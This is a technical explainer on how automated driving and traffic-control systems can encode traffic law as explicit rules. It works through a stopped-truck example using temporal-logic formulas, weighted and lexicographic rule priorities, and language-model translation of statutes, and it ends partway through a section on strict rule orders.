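# Explicit rules and explainability in AI for driving and traffic control

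## How automated driving and traffic control systems decide, and where rules can enter

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, without a human driver. Robotaxis are the most familiar example. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Traffic control systems set signals and assign routes from outside the vehicle. Both increasingly depend on learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

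Automated driving and traffic control systems both operate under law. An explicit rule is a constraint that people can read and a program can apply, such as a speed limit or a ban on showing green to two crossing streams of traffic. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a system produced a particular output. An explanation that cites a rule, such as "The vehicle crossed the line because the law lets drivers pass a stationary vehicle", is good only if the rule had some part in producing the output.

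### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical ADS as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module matches the data to a map to find the vehicle's position. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a trajectory, the sequence of positions and speeds for the vehicle to follow, and the control module converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can debug or replace one module without changing the rest.

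Suppose a truck has stopped in the vehicle's lane on a two-way road, and the only way past is across a solid centre line. Perception should report a stationary truck and a solid line beside it. Prediction is harder, because a truck unloading furniture and a truck at the back of a queue for a red light can look alike for several seconds. The planner has to compare waiting with passing, and passing means entering a lane where oncoming traffic has priority. Errors in one stage affect the stages after it. If perception classifies the solid line as broken, a planner that applies the law correctly to that input will still cross the line illegally.

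End-to-end models merge these steps. In the narrowest version, one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Engineers measure the error at the output and use it to adjust every layer, so the whole network learns the driving task at once. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. In a common training method they describe, the model first learns to imitate recorded human driving. It then trains on rare and dangerous situations through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes in simulation or on recorded cases.

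The term "end-to-end" is also used more broadly. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems contain maps of occupied space, lists of objects and even separate safety filters. They count as end-to-end because training ties all the parts to the final driving behaviour. Waymo's fleet uses such a system, which the company describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses the output of both to generate trajectories. Corrections pass through the whole model during training, but the model also outputs objects and road elements in a form that other software can read. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has called "end-to-end" a training strategy and not an architecture, according to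 *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

A program can apply a rule about a centre line only if something in the system represents that line. An engineer couldn't point to such a variable in a network that turns pixels directly into steering angles, but if a network outputs road elements and a trajectory, a program can compare the two.

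### The traffic-control counterpart

A signalised junction involves fewer decision steps than an automated vehicle. Detectors, often cameras or wire loops in the road surface, register vehicles as they arrive and wait. A controller estimates the demand on each approach, then chooses the next phase (a set of movements that get a green light together) and its length. Simple controllers follow a timetable or extend a green while vehicles keep arriving. Learned controllers choose phases using a policy that engineers have trained, usually in simulation, to reduce delay. On a railway, track sensors detect which sections trains occupy, and the controller chooses routes instead of phases.

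The signal controller picks from a short list of phases, and engineers can write out every conflict between them. Driving law has not been encoded nearly as completely. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) found that most research encodes only a subset of traffic rules, such as those for motorways, and described encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code as daunting.

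### What the law says about the stopped truck

Whether the vehicle may pass the truck depends on where the road is. In Britain, Rule 165 of the Highway Code (*Using the road*) bans overtaking across double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but it refers to an exception in Rule 129 (*Lines and lane markings on the road*). That rule allows a driver to cross the solid line "if necessary" to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. To apply the exception, a program needs tests for "necessary" and "clear", and a way to exclude a truck that is stationary because it is in a traffic queue.

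Two provisions of the 2011 Iowa Code are harder to reconcile. The Iowa Legislature's *Driving on right-hand side of roadway* permits driving left of the centre when an obstruction makes it necessary, as long as the driver yields to oncoming vehicles near enough to be an immediate hazard. A few sections later, the Iowa Legislature's *Prohibited passing* bars driving on the left "in overtaking and passing another vehicle or at any other time" where a distinctive centre line directs traffic to keep right. A programmer encoding both rules has to decide whether the exception for obstructions applies where there is such a line.

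In California, drivers must stay to the right of double solid yellow lines, with certain exceptions. One exception in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* applies when signs direct traffic to the other side of the road because the driver's own side is closed or blocked. Double-parked delivery trucks rarely come with such signs, but Waymo's cars now cross the line to pass them, as a human driver stuck behind one would. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gave this example in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said that drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but that they should not obstruct traffic either.

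### Four points where a rule can enter

It is unclear from Ludwick's account how the cars came to do this. An engineer who wants a vehicle to pass the truck only when passing is justified can add the rule at four points, and real systems often combine several of them.

The specification is the written statement of what counts as obeying the rule. For the truck, it might consist of a base rule, "do not cross a solid line", and an exception for bypassing a stalled vehicle with caution. Manas and colleagues cite a framework with this layered form, which Manas built earlier with Adrian Paschke. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a family of languages for conditions that unfold over time. A specification gives the planner, the training process and any later check a common definition of a violation, but it does not control anything by itself.

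A rule can also enter through the ranking of goals, either as a hard constraint, which the planner may never break, or as a soft constraint, which it may break with a penalty. Let J(τ) measure the delay and discomfort of a trajectory τ, and let v(τ) be the amount by which τ breaks the line rule. If the rule is hard, the planner minimises J(τ) over only those trajectories with v(τ) = 0. If the rule is soft, the planner minimises J(τ) + λv(τ) over all trajectories, where a larger weight λ penalises violations more heavily.

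Suppose a planner assigns 1 penalty point to each second of delay and a total of 60 to crossing the line. With the soft rule, it waits if the expected delay is 20 seconds but crosses the line to avoid a delay of five minutes, which would add 300 points. With the hard rule, it waits until the truck leaves, however long that takes. But not every rule should be soft. If the same planner assigned 10,000 points to a collision, a 1 per cent chance of one would add an expected penalty of 100. Crossing would then total 160 points, still less than 300, so the planner would accept that risk of a head-on crash to save five minutes. Designers can avoid such trades by making the most serious constraints hard, or by adopting a rule order, a ranking in which no amount of convenience outweighs a higher rule.

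Training is a less direct way to introduce rules. Human drivers go around stopped trucks, so a model that imitates them will tend to do so too, and it will also pick up whatever the drivers in the data did wrong. Reinforcement learning lets engineers influence behaviour more deliberately, since they can subtract reward for illegal crossings. Nebot and Berrio Perez list legality, collision avoidance and correct yielding among the outcomes that developers reward at this stage. Both methods produce a tendency in the network's behaviour rather than a rule that someone could find by inspecting the trained network.

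The last point where rules can enter is at run time, after the planner has proposed a trajectory and before the vehicle follows it. A safety filter checks the proposal and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a constraint. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored event report, describes an NVIDIA design that product director Matt Cragun presented in September 2026. The design runs a conventional planner and a reasoning model side by side, and an arbitration layer evaluates both trajectories and selects one. A run-time check depends on its specification, and one that contained the base rule without the exception would veto every lawful pass and hold the vehicle behind the truck. Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques,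 so the layer may itself need some of the assurance it is meant to provide.

Rules can enter a junction's control system at the same four points. Engineers specify which green signals conflict, rank an approaching ambulance above a long queue, reward a learned controller for short delays, and install a monitor that switches the lights to flashing if two conflicting greens appear.

### Why hand-written rules fall short

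Developers tried for about two decades to write enough rules. As Nebot and Berrio Perez explain, the range of driving situations has no practical limit, and engineers could spend years adding special cases for events that human drivers handle without thinking. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said that the company gave up its explicit modular software because "codifying human values was really difficult". Elluswamy's example, reported by the trade site Teslarati, is the choice between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. This is the truck problem with lower stakes, and the right answer depends on the depth of the puddle and the view ahead. Tesla has a commercial interest in this argument, but the difficulty is real, since applying the words "necessary" and "clear" in Rule 129 takes the same kind of judgement.

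A correct rule can also fail because of the procedures around it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests piled up and the responses came late. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them, and Waymo suspended its service.

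### Why learning alone is hard to assure

Learned models cope better with variety, but it is harder to show that they work correctly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and concepts and are often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically scales better.

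A trained network contains millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which can be read as a reason for its decisions. When a network steers across a centre line, it outputs only a trajectory, unless its designers have built in something else. Waymo uses this as an argument against pure end-to-end designs. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, added in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a vehicle on the road has no refresh button. Waymo is criticising its competitors here, but independent safety researchers share the worry. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Missy Cummings warns that such vehicles could fail once events stop matching the patterns in their past data. Philip Koopman grants in the same article that Tesla's software seemed to work much better after the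 switch to end-to-end AI, which is part of why he calls the approach seductive as well as dangerous.

Rare cases are the main problem because tests provide little evidence about them. If a vehicle meets a stopped truck 3,000 times and never makes an unlawful pass, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials). Even this assumes that the 3,000 trucks resemble the ones the vehicle will meet later. There may be only a handful of trials, or none, with a truck on a bend in fog. Testers do not need thousands of trials to show that a hard constraint in a run-time check forbids a given trajectory, although the check still depends on perception to detect the line and the oncoming car.

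### What an explanation can be, and who needs it

An "explanation" can be an account of a single decision, such as that the vehicle crossed the line because it had classified the truck as stalled and detected no oncoming traffic. It can also mean an understanding of the whole model, good enough to predict what the vehicle will do behind trucks it has not encountered before, at night or with a cyclist alongside. Even many good accounts of single decisions do not provide that understanding, since a new scene may activate different parts of the network.

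An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds right but doesn't reflect what actually produced the decision. In April 2024, a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger crossed a double yellow line in San Francisco and drove at least a block on the wrong side of the road, past a group of cyclists. Waymo said the car had moved over out of concern for the cyclists and then stayed in the opposite lane too long (The Washington Times, 2024). That is plausible, because a considerate human might do the same, but no bystander could see whether it was what happened inside the system. One test would be to replay the recorded scene without the cyclists and see whether the planner still crosses the line. If it does, the cyclists were not the reason. The distinction matters more for driving VLAs, models that output written reasons together with a trajectory, because fluent text almost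 always sounds plausible.

How much of this a person needs depends on their job. An engineer wants to know which component to change and whether the change will fix similar cases. If the vehicle waited ten minutes behind the truck, the fault may lie in perception, in the weight λ or in an overcautious filter, and each needs a different fix. Readable intermediate outputs help engineers find the fault. Understanding AI notes that Waymo's engineers can test the sensor module separately by comparing the objects it reports with the objects that were really there.

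An account of one truck's behavior is less useful to an approval authority, which has to judge, before wide deployment, how the system will behave in all the conditions where the developer wants to operate it. Manas and colleagues describe one form the evidence could take, a structured argument that the vehicle breaks traffic law only in justifiable circumstances. Because this claim covers the whole system, accounts of individual decisions can support it only as samples.

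An investigator starts from one event and works backwards. When the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, it described how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its side while the red lights flashed. An investigator then needs to know what the system had detected at each moment, which rule applied and whether anything justified breaking it. Police in San Bruno, California, got no such answers when they pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Bindley reports that a company operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. Later investigators depend on what the vehicle recorded at the time. Manas and colleagues give an example of a useful entry from a monitor that checks compliance continuously, which records that the vehicle exceeded the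 lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle, within the acceptable deviation for an emergency.

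## Turning a traffic law into a formula a machine can check

A monitor can record that a vehicle exceeded its lane boundary by 0.2 metres only if someone has defined the boundary, how to measure the distance and what excuses the breach. Traffic law seldom defines these. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) explains that the rules stay imprecise because courts have to be able to judge cases even when evidence is missing. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, which makes exact checks possible, but engineers first have to turn the law into formal rules precise enough for a program to decide whether a trajectory obeys them.

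### Four steps from statute to formula

A team at the Technical University of Munich formalised a set of rules for German motorways in four steps. The rule on following distance shows how the steps work.

The team first extracted everything relevant from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their national codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers. The main sources for following distance are section 4(1) of the StVO and article 13(5) of the convention.

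The team next made the rule concrete while keeping it in ordinary language. Section 4(1) covers both the distance to the vehicle ahead and braking without good reason, so the team split it in two. The distance rule requires a vehicle to stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the team's rule gives the follower three seconds to restore it. Lawyers can review the rule at this stage without reading logical formulas.

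The team then defined predicates, statements that are true or false of a traffic scene at a given moment. "In front of" compares the rear bumper of one vehicle with the front bumper of another. "Cut in" is true of a vehicle that occupies more than one lane, overlaps the follower's lane and is heading towards it. Many predicates appear in several rules, so the team kept them modular.

The last step combined the predicates into a formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

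always ( same lane AND in front AND NOT cut in during the last 3 s → keeps safe distance )

The arrow means "if ... then". The formula is written in metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches time limits to true-or-false statements. "Keeps safe distance" has its own formula, which also matters for checks while the vehicle is driving.

Making the rule concrete requires the most judgement. For example, a driver may pass a slow queue on the right, but only at a slightly higher speed. The team defined "slightly higher" as less than 20 km/h faster, congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane moving at 10 km/h or less, and abrupt braking as braking harder than 2 m/s². Changing one of these numbers can change whether a trajectory counts as lawful, even though the law stays the same.

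Maierhofer and colleagues ran the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 37 per cent of the vehicles obeyed every rule tested, about 63 per cent kept a safe distance and 78 per cent kept to the speed limit. Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, but those situations never arose in the recordings. The results for these rules show that the formulas raised no false alarms, but do not show whether they would detect a real violation.

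### Intersections

Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, applied the same steps to stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first. They cite the statute for each rule and, for most, court rulings or a legal commentary. Lawyers at the University of Würzburg advised them.

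The stop-sign rule requires that a vehicle passing the stop line has, at some earlier point, stood still in front of it for three seconds. The legal text for the sign requires drivers to stop and give way but sets no duration for the stop, so the three seconds are a choice made in writing the formula. The definitions of "in front of the line" (within 1 metre) and "still" (no faster than 0.1 m/s) are also choices. The rule for yellow lights applies only if the vehicle could have stopped without braking harder than 4 m/s².

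At two recorded junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles complied with the stop rule. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule, which means that compliance was lower among those that did pass one. The violators rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it. A police officer might let many of them go, but the formula counts them all as violations unless someone adds a tolerance. The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, police officers directing traffic and junctions with a blocked view.

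### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The MTL formulas return only true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits to Maler and Nickovic (2004), works directly on measured quantities such as distance and speed, so it can also give a robustness value. This number is positive if a trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule, and its size shows by how much.

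For a simple condition such as "the distance d is at least 0", the robustness is d itself. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. STL has three main operators for time:

| Operator | Holds when | Robustness | Example with the stopped truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead | The smallest value of φ in that interval | For the next 10 s, the car stays at least 1 m from the truck |
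| Eventually, F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the interval | The largest value of φ in that interval | Within 15 s of pulling out, the car is back in its own lane |
| Until, φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ holds at every moment before it | See below | The car stays behind the truck until the oncoming lane is clear |

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the robustness of "until" at time t as

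max over t′ in [t+a, t+b] of min( ρ(ψ, t′), min over t″ in [t, t′) of ρ(φ, t″) )

where ρ stands for robustness. For each moment t′ at which ψ might hold, the formula takes the margin of ψ there or the worst margin of φ beforehand, whichever is smaller. It then picks the best such moment.

The formula's "until" is stricter than the English word because it requires the awaited event to happen within the interval. If the interval is 60 seconds and the oncoming lane does not clear in that time, the formula fails, even though the car correctly waited behind the truck throughout. The engineer has to add "or the car stays behind the truck throughout".

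### Working the solid-line rule

Let d be the distance in metres from the car's left edge to the centre line, negative when the car is over the line. (The example assumes driving on the right.) The base rule is

G ( solid → d ≥ 0 )

or "always, where the line is solid, the distance from the car's left edge to the line is at least 0". Suppose the line is solid throughout and the car passes the truck with distances of 0.6, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2 metres at four successive moments. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −0.4 metres. The car broke the rule, and at worst it was 0.4 metres over the line.

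The condition "solid" has no distance attached, so a program can give it a large value, say 100 when it is true and −100 when it is false. "If solid, then d ≥ 0" is the same as "not solid, or d ≥ 0", and the value of an "or" statement is the larger of the values of its two parts. With a solid line, the value at the third moment is the larger of −100 and −0.4, which is −0.4. If the line were broken at that point, the value would be the larger of 100 and −0.4, which is 100, and the robustness of the whole trajectory would rise to 0.2.

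Now add an exception for a blocked lane:

G ( solid → ( d ≥ 0 OR ( blocked AND clear ) ) )

"Blocked" is true while the truck stands in the lane. "Clear" can have a margin, such as the free stretch of oncoming road beyond what the pass requires. 25 metres of spare road and 0.4 metres over a line cannot be compared directly, so the program has to scale them. Zeng and colleagues divide each quantity by a typical size. In the table, the typical size is 1 metre for the line and 50 metres for the road, and the truck stands still throughout.

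| Moment | Distance to line | Spare oncoming road | Scaled road margin | Larger of the two scaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 m | 45 m | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 m | 35 m | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 m | 25 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 m | 15 m | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimum of the last column is 0.3, so the same trajectory now satisfies the rule. If a faster oncoming car made the clear road ahead 10 metres too short at the third moment, the road margin would be −0.2 and the pass would break the rule again. The pass would also break the rule if the truck drove off before the car crossed the line, because "blocked" would then be false and the value would return to −0.4.

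The choice of scale affects the size of the robustness but never its sign, so it matters for a planner that compares trajectories by their robustness but not for a monitor that reports only violations. This kind of robustness also doesn't depend on duration, so a car that is 0.4 metres over the line gets −0.4 whether it stays there for a tenth of a second or a minute. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes a separate measure, temporal robustness, for how well a formula's result holds up when events happen early or late.

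### What resists formalisation

The arithmetic is easy once "blocked" and "clear" are defined, but German case law shows how hard it is to define them. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules from court decisions on Sign 295, the solid white line. One forbids drivers from crossing the line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped for oncoming traffic before turning left. If an engineer defined "blocked" as "the vehicle ahead has a speed of zero", the program would permit this pass. To distinguish a vehicle waiting to turn from one that is blocking the road, the program needs information about why the vehicle stopped, which its sensors cannot measure directly.

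The courts also complicate the distance d. The vehicle's body and cargo may not protrude over the centre line, so the "left edge" has to include the load. But properly stored cargo may protrude if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. The line's position also matters because drivers may cross a solid white line that marks the right-hand edge of the carriageway. A perception system that reports only "solid white line" therefore does not provide enough information to apply the rule.

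The legal sources give no threshold for some terms. Another of the 20 rules permits crossing the line "only in exceptional cases", and the British exception for passing a stationary vehicle depends on the word "necessary". An engineer can decide that passing becomes necessary after the vehicle has stood still for 30 seconds, but that number is a guess about what a court would accept. Sometimes a concrete substitute changes the rule. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) replaces the German requirement to drive at a speed that allows constant control with concrete conditions, such as a speed below the limit. A car driving on ice at just under a 100 km/h limit could then satisfy the formula and still break the law.

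Exceptions greatly increase the work of formalising a law, because each one requires new predicates and can have exceptions of its own. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a project on overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that handled exceptions by giving rules priorities. Priorities also help when two rules directly conflict.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that requirements also vary by jurisdiction, even between cities in one country, and that amendments take effect on particular dates. A formula for the truck therefore needs a record of where and when it applies. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models combine traffic rules, never mixes rules from different countries in one test item. Predicates such as "in front of" can be reused from Germany to Iowa,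 but the exception for a blocked lane cannot. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules in the literature when they wrote *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, and five years later most projects still covered only part of a traffic code.

### Deontic logic, Prolog and machine-checked proof

Temporal logic suits driving because so many rules concern order and duration. Its simplest common form, linear temporal logic, handles order but not durations, so it cannot express "stand still for three seconds". Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) combines temporal operators with names for individual vehicles and operators for space, such as "in the cell to the left". This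 makes overtaking easier to describe, but the logic divides the road into a grid that is too coarse to measure 0.4 metres.

Unlike these logics, deontic logic distinguishes what the law permits from what it requires, using operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. In their survey, Manas and colleagues say that early work used it to treat laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes break with justification. Under the STL formula above, a car that crosses the line lawfully commits no violation. A deontic version can represent the crossing as a justified breach of a duty that still applies, which may be closer to how a lawyer would describe it.

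Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Zin and colleagues use it with labels for prohibition, permission and obligation. Their clause for the solid line concludes that overtaking is prohibited if seven conditions hold, including that both vehicles are in the same lane, that a solid white line separates this lane from the oncoming one, and that the driver would use the oncoming lane to overtake. The clause does not prohibit overtaking without touching the line, which German courts allow. Prolog's main weakness here is that it has no built-in temporal operators, so when a language model translated rules like "Stop until the light turns green", it tended to produce a fixed prohibition.

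Machine-checked proof addresses a different problem, whether the program matches the definitions. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) wrote German overtaking rules using abstract statements such as "maintaining safe distance". They then defined each statement in terms of position, velocity and acceleration, verified the definitions in Isabelle, and generated the monitoring code from the result. Isabelle is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. This method guards against mistakes in translating the formula into code, which a programmer could easily make. But it took experts to formalise just three rules, and a proof cannot show that a definition of safe distance is the one a German court would use.

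### Translation by language models

Jian and colleagues describe hand-written rule bases as labour-intensive to build and costly to maintain as laws change. Language models could produce first drafts much faster. *TR2MTL* was an early test of this, using 50 rules from German law and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 73 per cent of them correctly into MTL when its prompt included worked, step-by-step examples, and 44 per cent without the steps. The most common errors were in logical connectives. For instance, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but the formula needs "or" because no vehicle is at both at once. The researchers had already removed some ambiguities from the rules by hand, so GPT-4 was not tested on the vaguest wording.

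Zin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 20 Sign 295 rules, which they had translated into English without changing the legal phrasing. Their four-stage prompt has the model identify who does what under which conditions, describe the scene with the facts that the rule leaves implicit, map these to logical predicates, and write the final Prolog code with a short explanation. With this prompt, the model translated 15 rules correctly (75 per cent). A baseline that translated the ordinary wording directly got 12 right (60 per cent), and one that started from a more regular form of English got 11 (55 per cent). Both baselines had 19 worked examples, while the four-stage prompt had none.

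The four-stage prompt translated only three more rules correctly than direct translation did. It corrected four translations and made one correct translation wrong, which is too few changes to rule out chance. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

The errors are more informative than the totals. Direct translation produced "and" instead of "or" in a rule about lanes where drivers may go straight or turn left. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They failed because they missed that the narrow lane is the reason for the ban. The model often kept vague terms, producing predicates like "safe distance" with no number. It captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

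*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) takes a different approach in a larger test with newer models, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. The model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent or find a case where they differ, then compares the two formulas. If they differ, a model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it.

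This method does not need a correct answer to compare against, so it yields no accuracy figure to compare with the 75 per cent. Instead, a separate language model judged whether each rule's English back-translation still meant the same as the original. Across traffic law and a set of wildlife rules, rules that failed the solver's check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The paper describes the check as necessary but not sufficient, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. If the model always treats "stationary vehicle" as including one in a traffic queue, the formulas will match and both will permit an unlawful pass.

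A system has to find the right legal provision before it can apply a formula. Jian and colleagues split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify which features of a traffic scene each one covered. Without extra training, the model found about 96 per cent of the correct features, but only about 19 per cent of its answers were right. For example, it tended to classify any provision that mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections. Training it on a structured list of scene features raised the share of right answers to 76 per cent. The team then installed the pipeline as a monitor in a field test of 20 automated driving systems, where experts confirmed its findings. It found that 85 per cent of the systems illegally crossed lane markings, including double solid yellow lines.

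### Who has to check the result

Software can do part of the checking. In Zeng and colleagues' system for generating test scenarios, a type checker returns a language model's draft for repair if it breaks the rules of the formal language. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) uses one language model to write a program from traffic regulations and another to judge whether the program matches their intent, repeating the cycle until both the judge and the compiler accept it. The compiler can reject a malformed program but doesn't check whether it reflects the law. The judging model is meant to check this, though it may misread the regulations in the same way as the first model.

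People therefore still have to approve the meaning. Zin and colleagues designed their prompt to work without human intervention, but they conclude that experts are still essential for checking that the rules are legally sound. With the four steps from Munich, a lawyer could review the concrete sentence and its thresholds, and an engineer who knows the logic could check that the formula matches the sentence.

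A lawyer can use test scenes to check a formula without reading it. In the intersection study, Maierhofer and colleagues built scenes by hand for every rule, because recorded and simulated traffic might not include the situations that mattered. For the solid line, a lawyer could decide whether local law allows a driver to cross it to pass a truck that is unloading, a truck at the back of a queue, or a car waiting to turn left, all with the oncoming lane clear. A formula that defines "blocked" as "speed zero" would permit a pass in all three scenes, and the lawyer could see from those results that it was wrong.

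## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

Formulas that each match the law can still conflict. Suppose the stopped truck leaves too little room to pass inside the lane, and the formula for the solid line has no exception for a blocked lane. The car can wait and lose 60 metres of progress, cross the line by 0.8 metres, or squeeze past inside the lane with 0.8 metres less than the required clearance from the truck. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what gives way.

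Engineers call this minimum-violation planning, and Manas and colleagues describe it as choosing the "lesser evil". *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a fallback. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The vehicle plans to break a rule only if both fail.

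### Weighted sums

The most common method gives each rule a weight and adds up the penalties. Suppose the weights per metre are 100 for clearance, 10 for the line and 0.1 for progress:

| Option | Violation or loss | Weight per metre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 m of progress | 0.1 | 6 |
| Cross the line | 0.8 m over the line | 10 | 8 |
| Squeeze past | 0.8 m short of the required clearance | 100 | 80 |

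The car waits because waiting has the lowest penalty, 6. If waiting set the car back 100 metres, that penalty would rise to 10 and the car would cross the line. Clearance can also give way. If a barrier stood where the line is, the car would squeeze past the truck once waiting set it back more than 800 metres.

The penalty for waiting also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Halder and colleagues' planner looks 3 seconds ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time. With such a short horizon, the penalty would never exceed about 4.2 points, and the car would stay behind the truck indefinitely unless the program also counted the delay so far.

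*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from the truck developer Torc Robotics, uses the weighted approach. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights differ between tiers by orders of magnitude. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so even collision avoidance is a soft constraint. The researchers acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

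Their planner squares each violation, which makes the calculation more reliable but gives small violations almost no penalty. In the truck example, with squared penalties and the weights above, a car that could choose how far to cross would go 0.73 metres over the line and stay 0.07 metres short of the required clearance. Moving another 0.07 metres across would satisfy the clearance rule, but it would increase the penalty for crossing the line by more than it reduced the penalty for insufficient clearance.

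In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner typically needed 28 milliseconds per plan. Its average compliance with safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers', although compliance with the speed limit fell by 2.3 points. The planner logs how far it violated each rule at every step, so an engineer can see which rule gave way.

That log doesn't make the weights easier to choose. Halder and colleagues object that good weights vary greatly between scenarios, that people misread them, and that quantities in different units often need rescaling before anyone can add them.

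### Strict orders

Under a strict order, also called a lexicographic order, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. The planner compares the options on the highest rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. If clearance ranks first, the line second and progress third, the planner rejects squeezing past the truck because of clearance, then rejects crossing the line. The car therefore waits until the truck moves, however much progress it loses.

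Each option in this example violates exactly one rule or goal, so the car violates whichever ranks lowest. If staying within the line ranks lowest, the car crosses it, and if keeping clearance ranks lowest, the car squeezes past.

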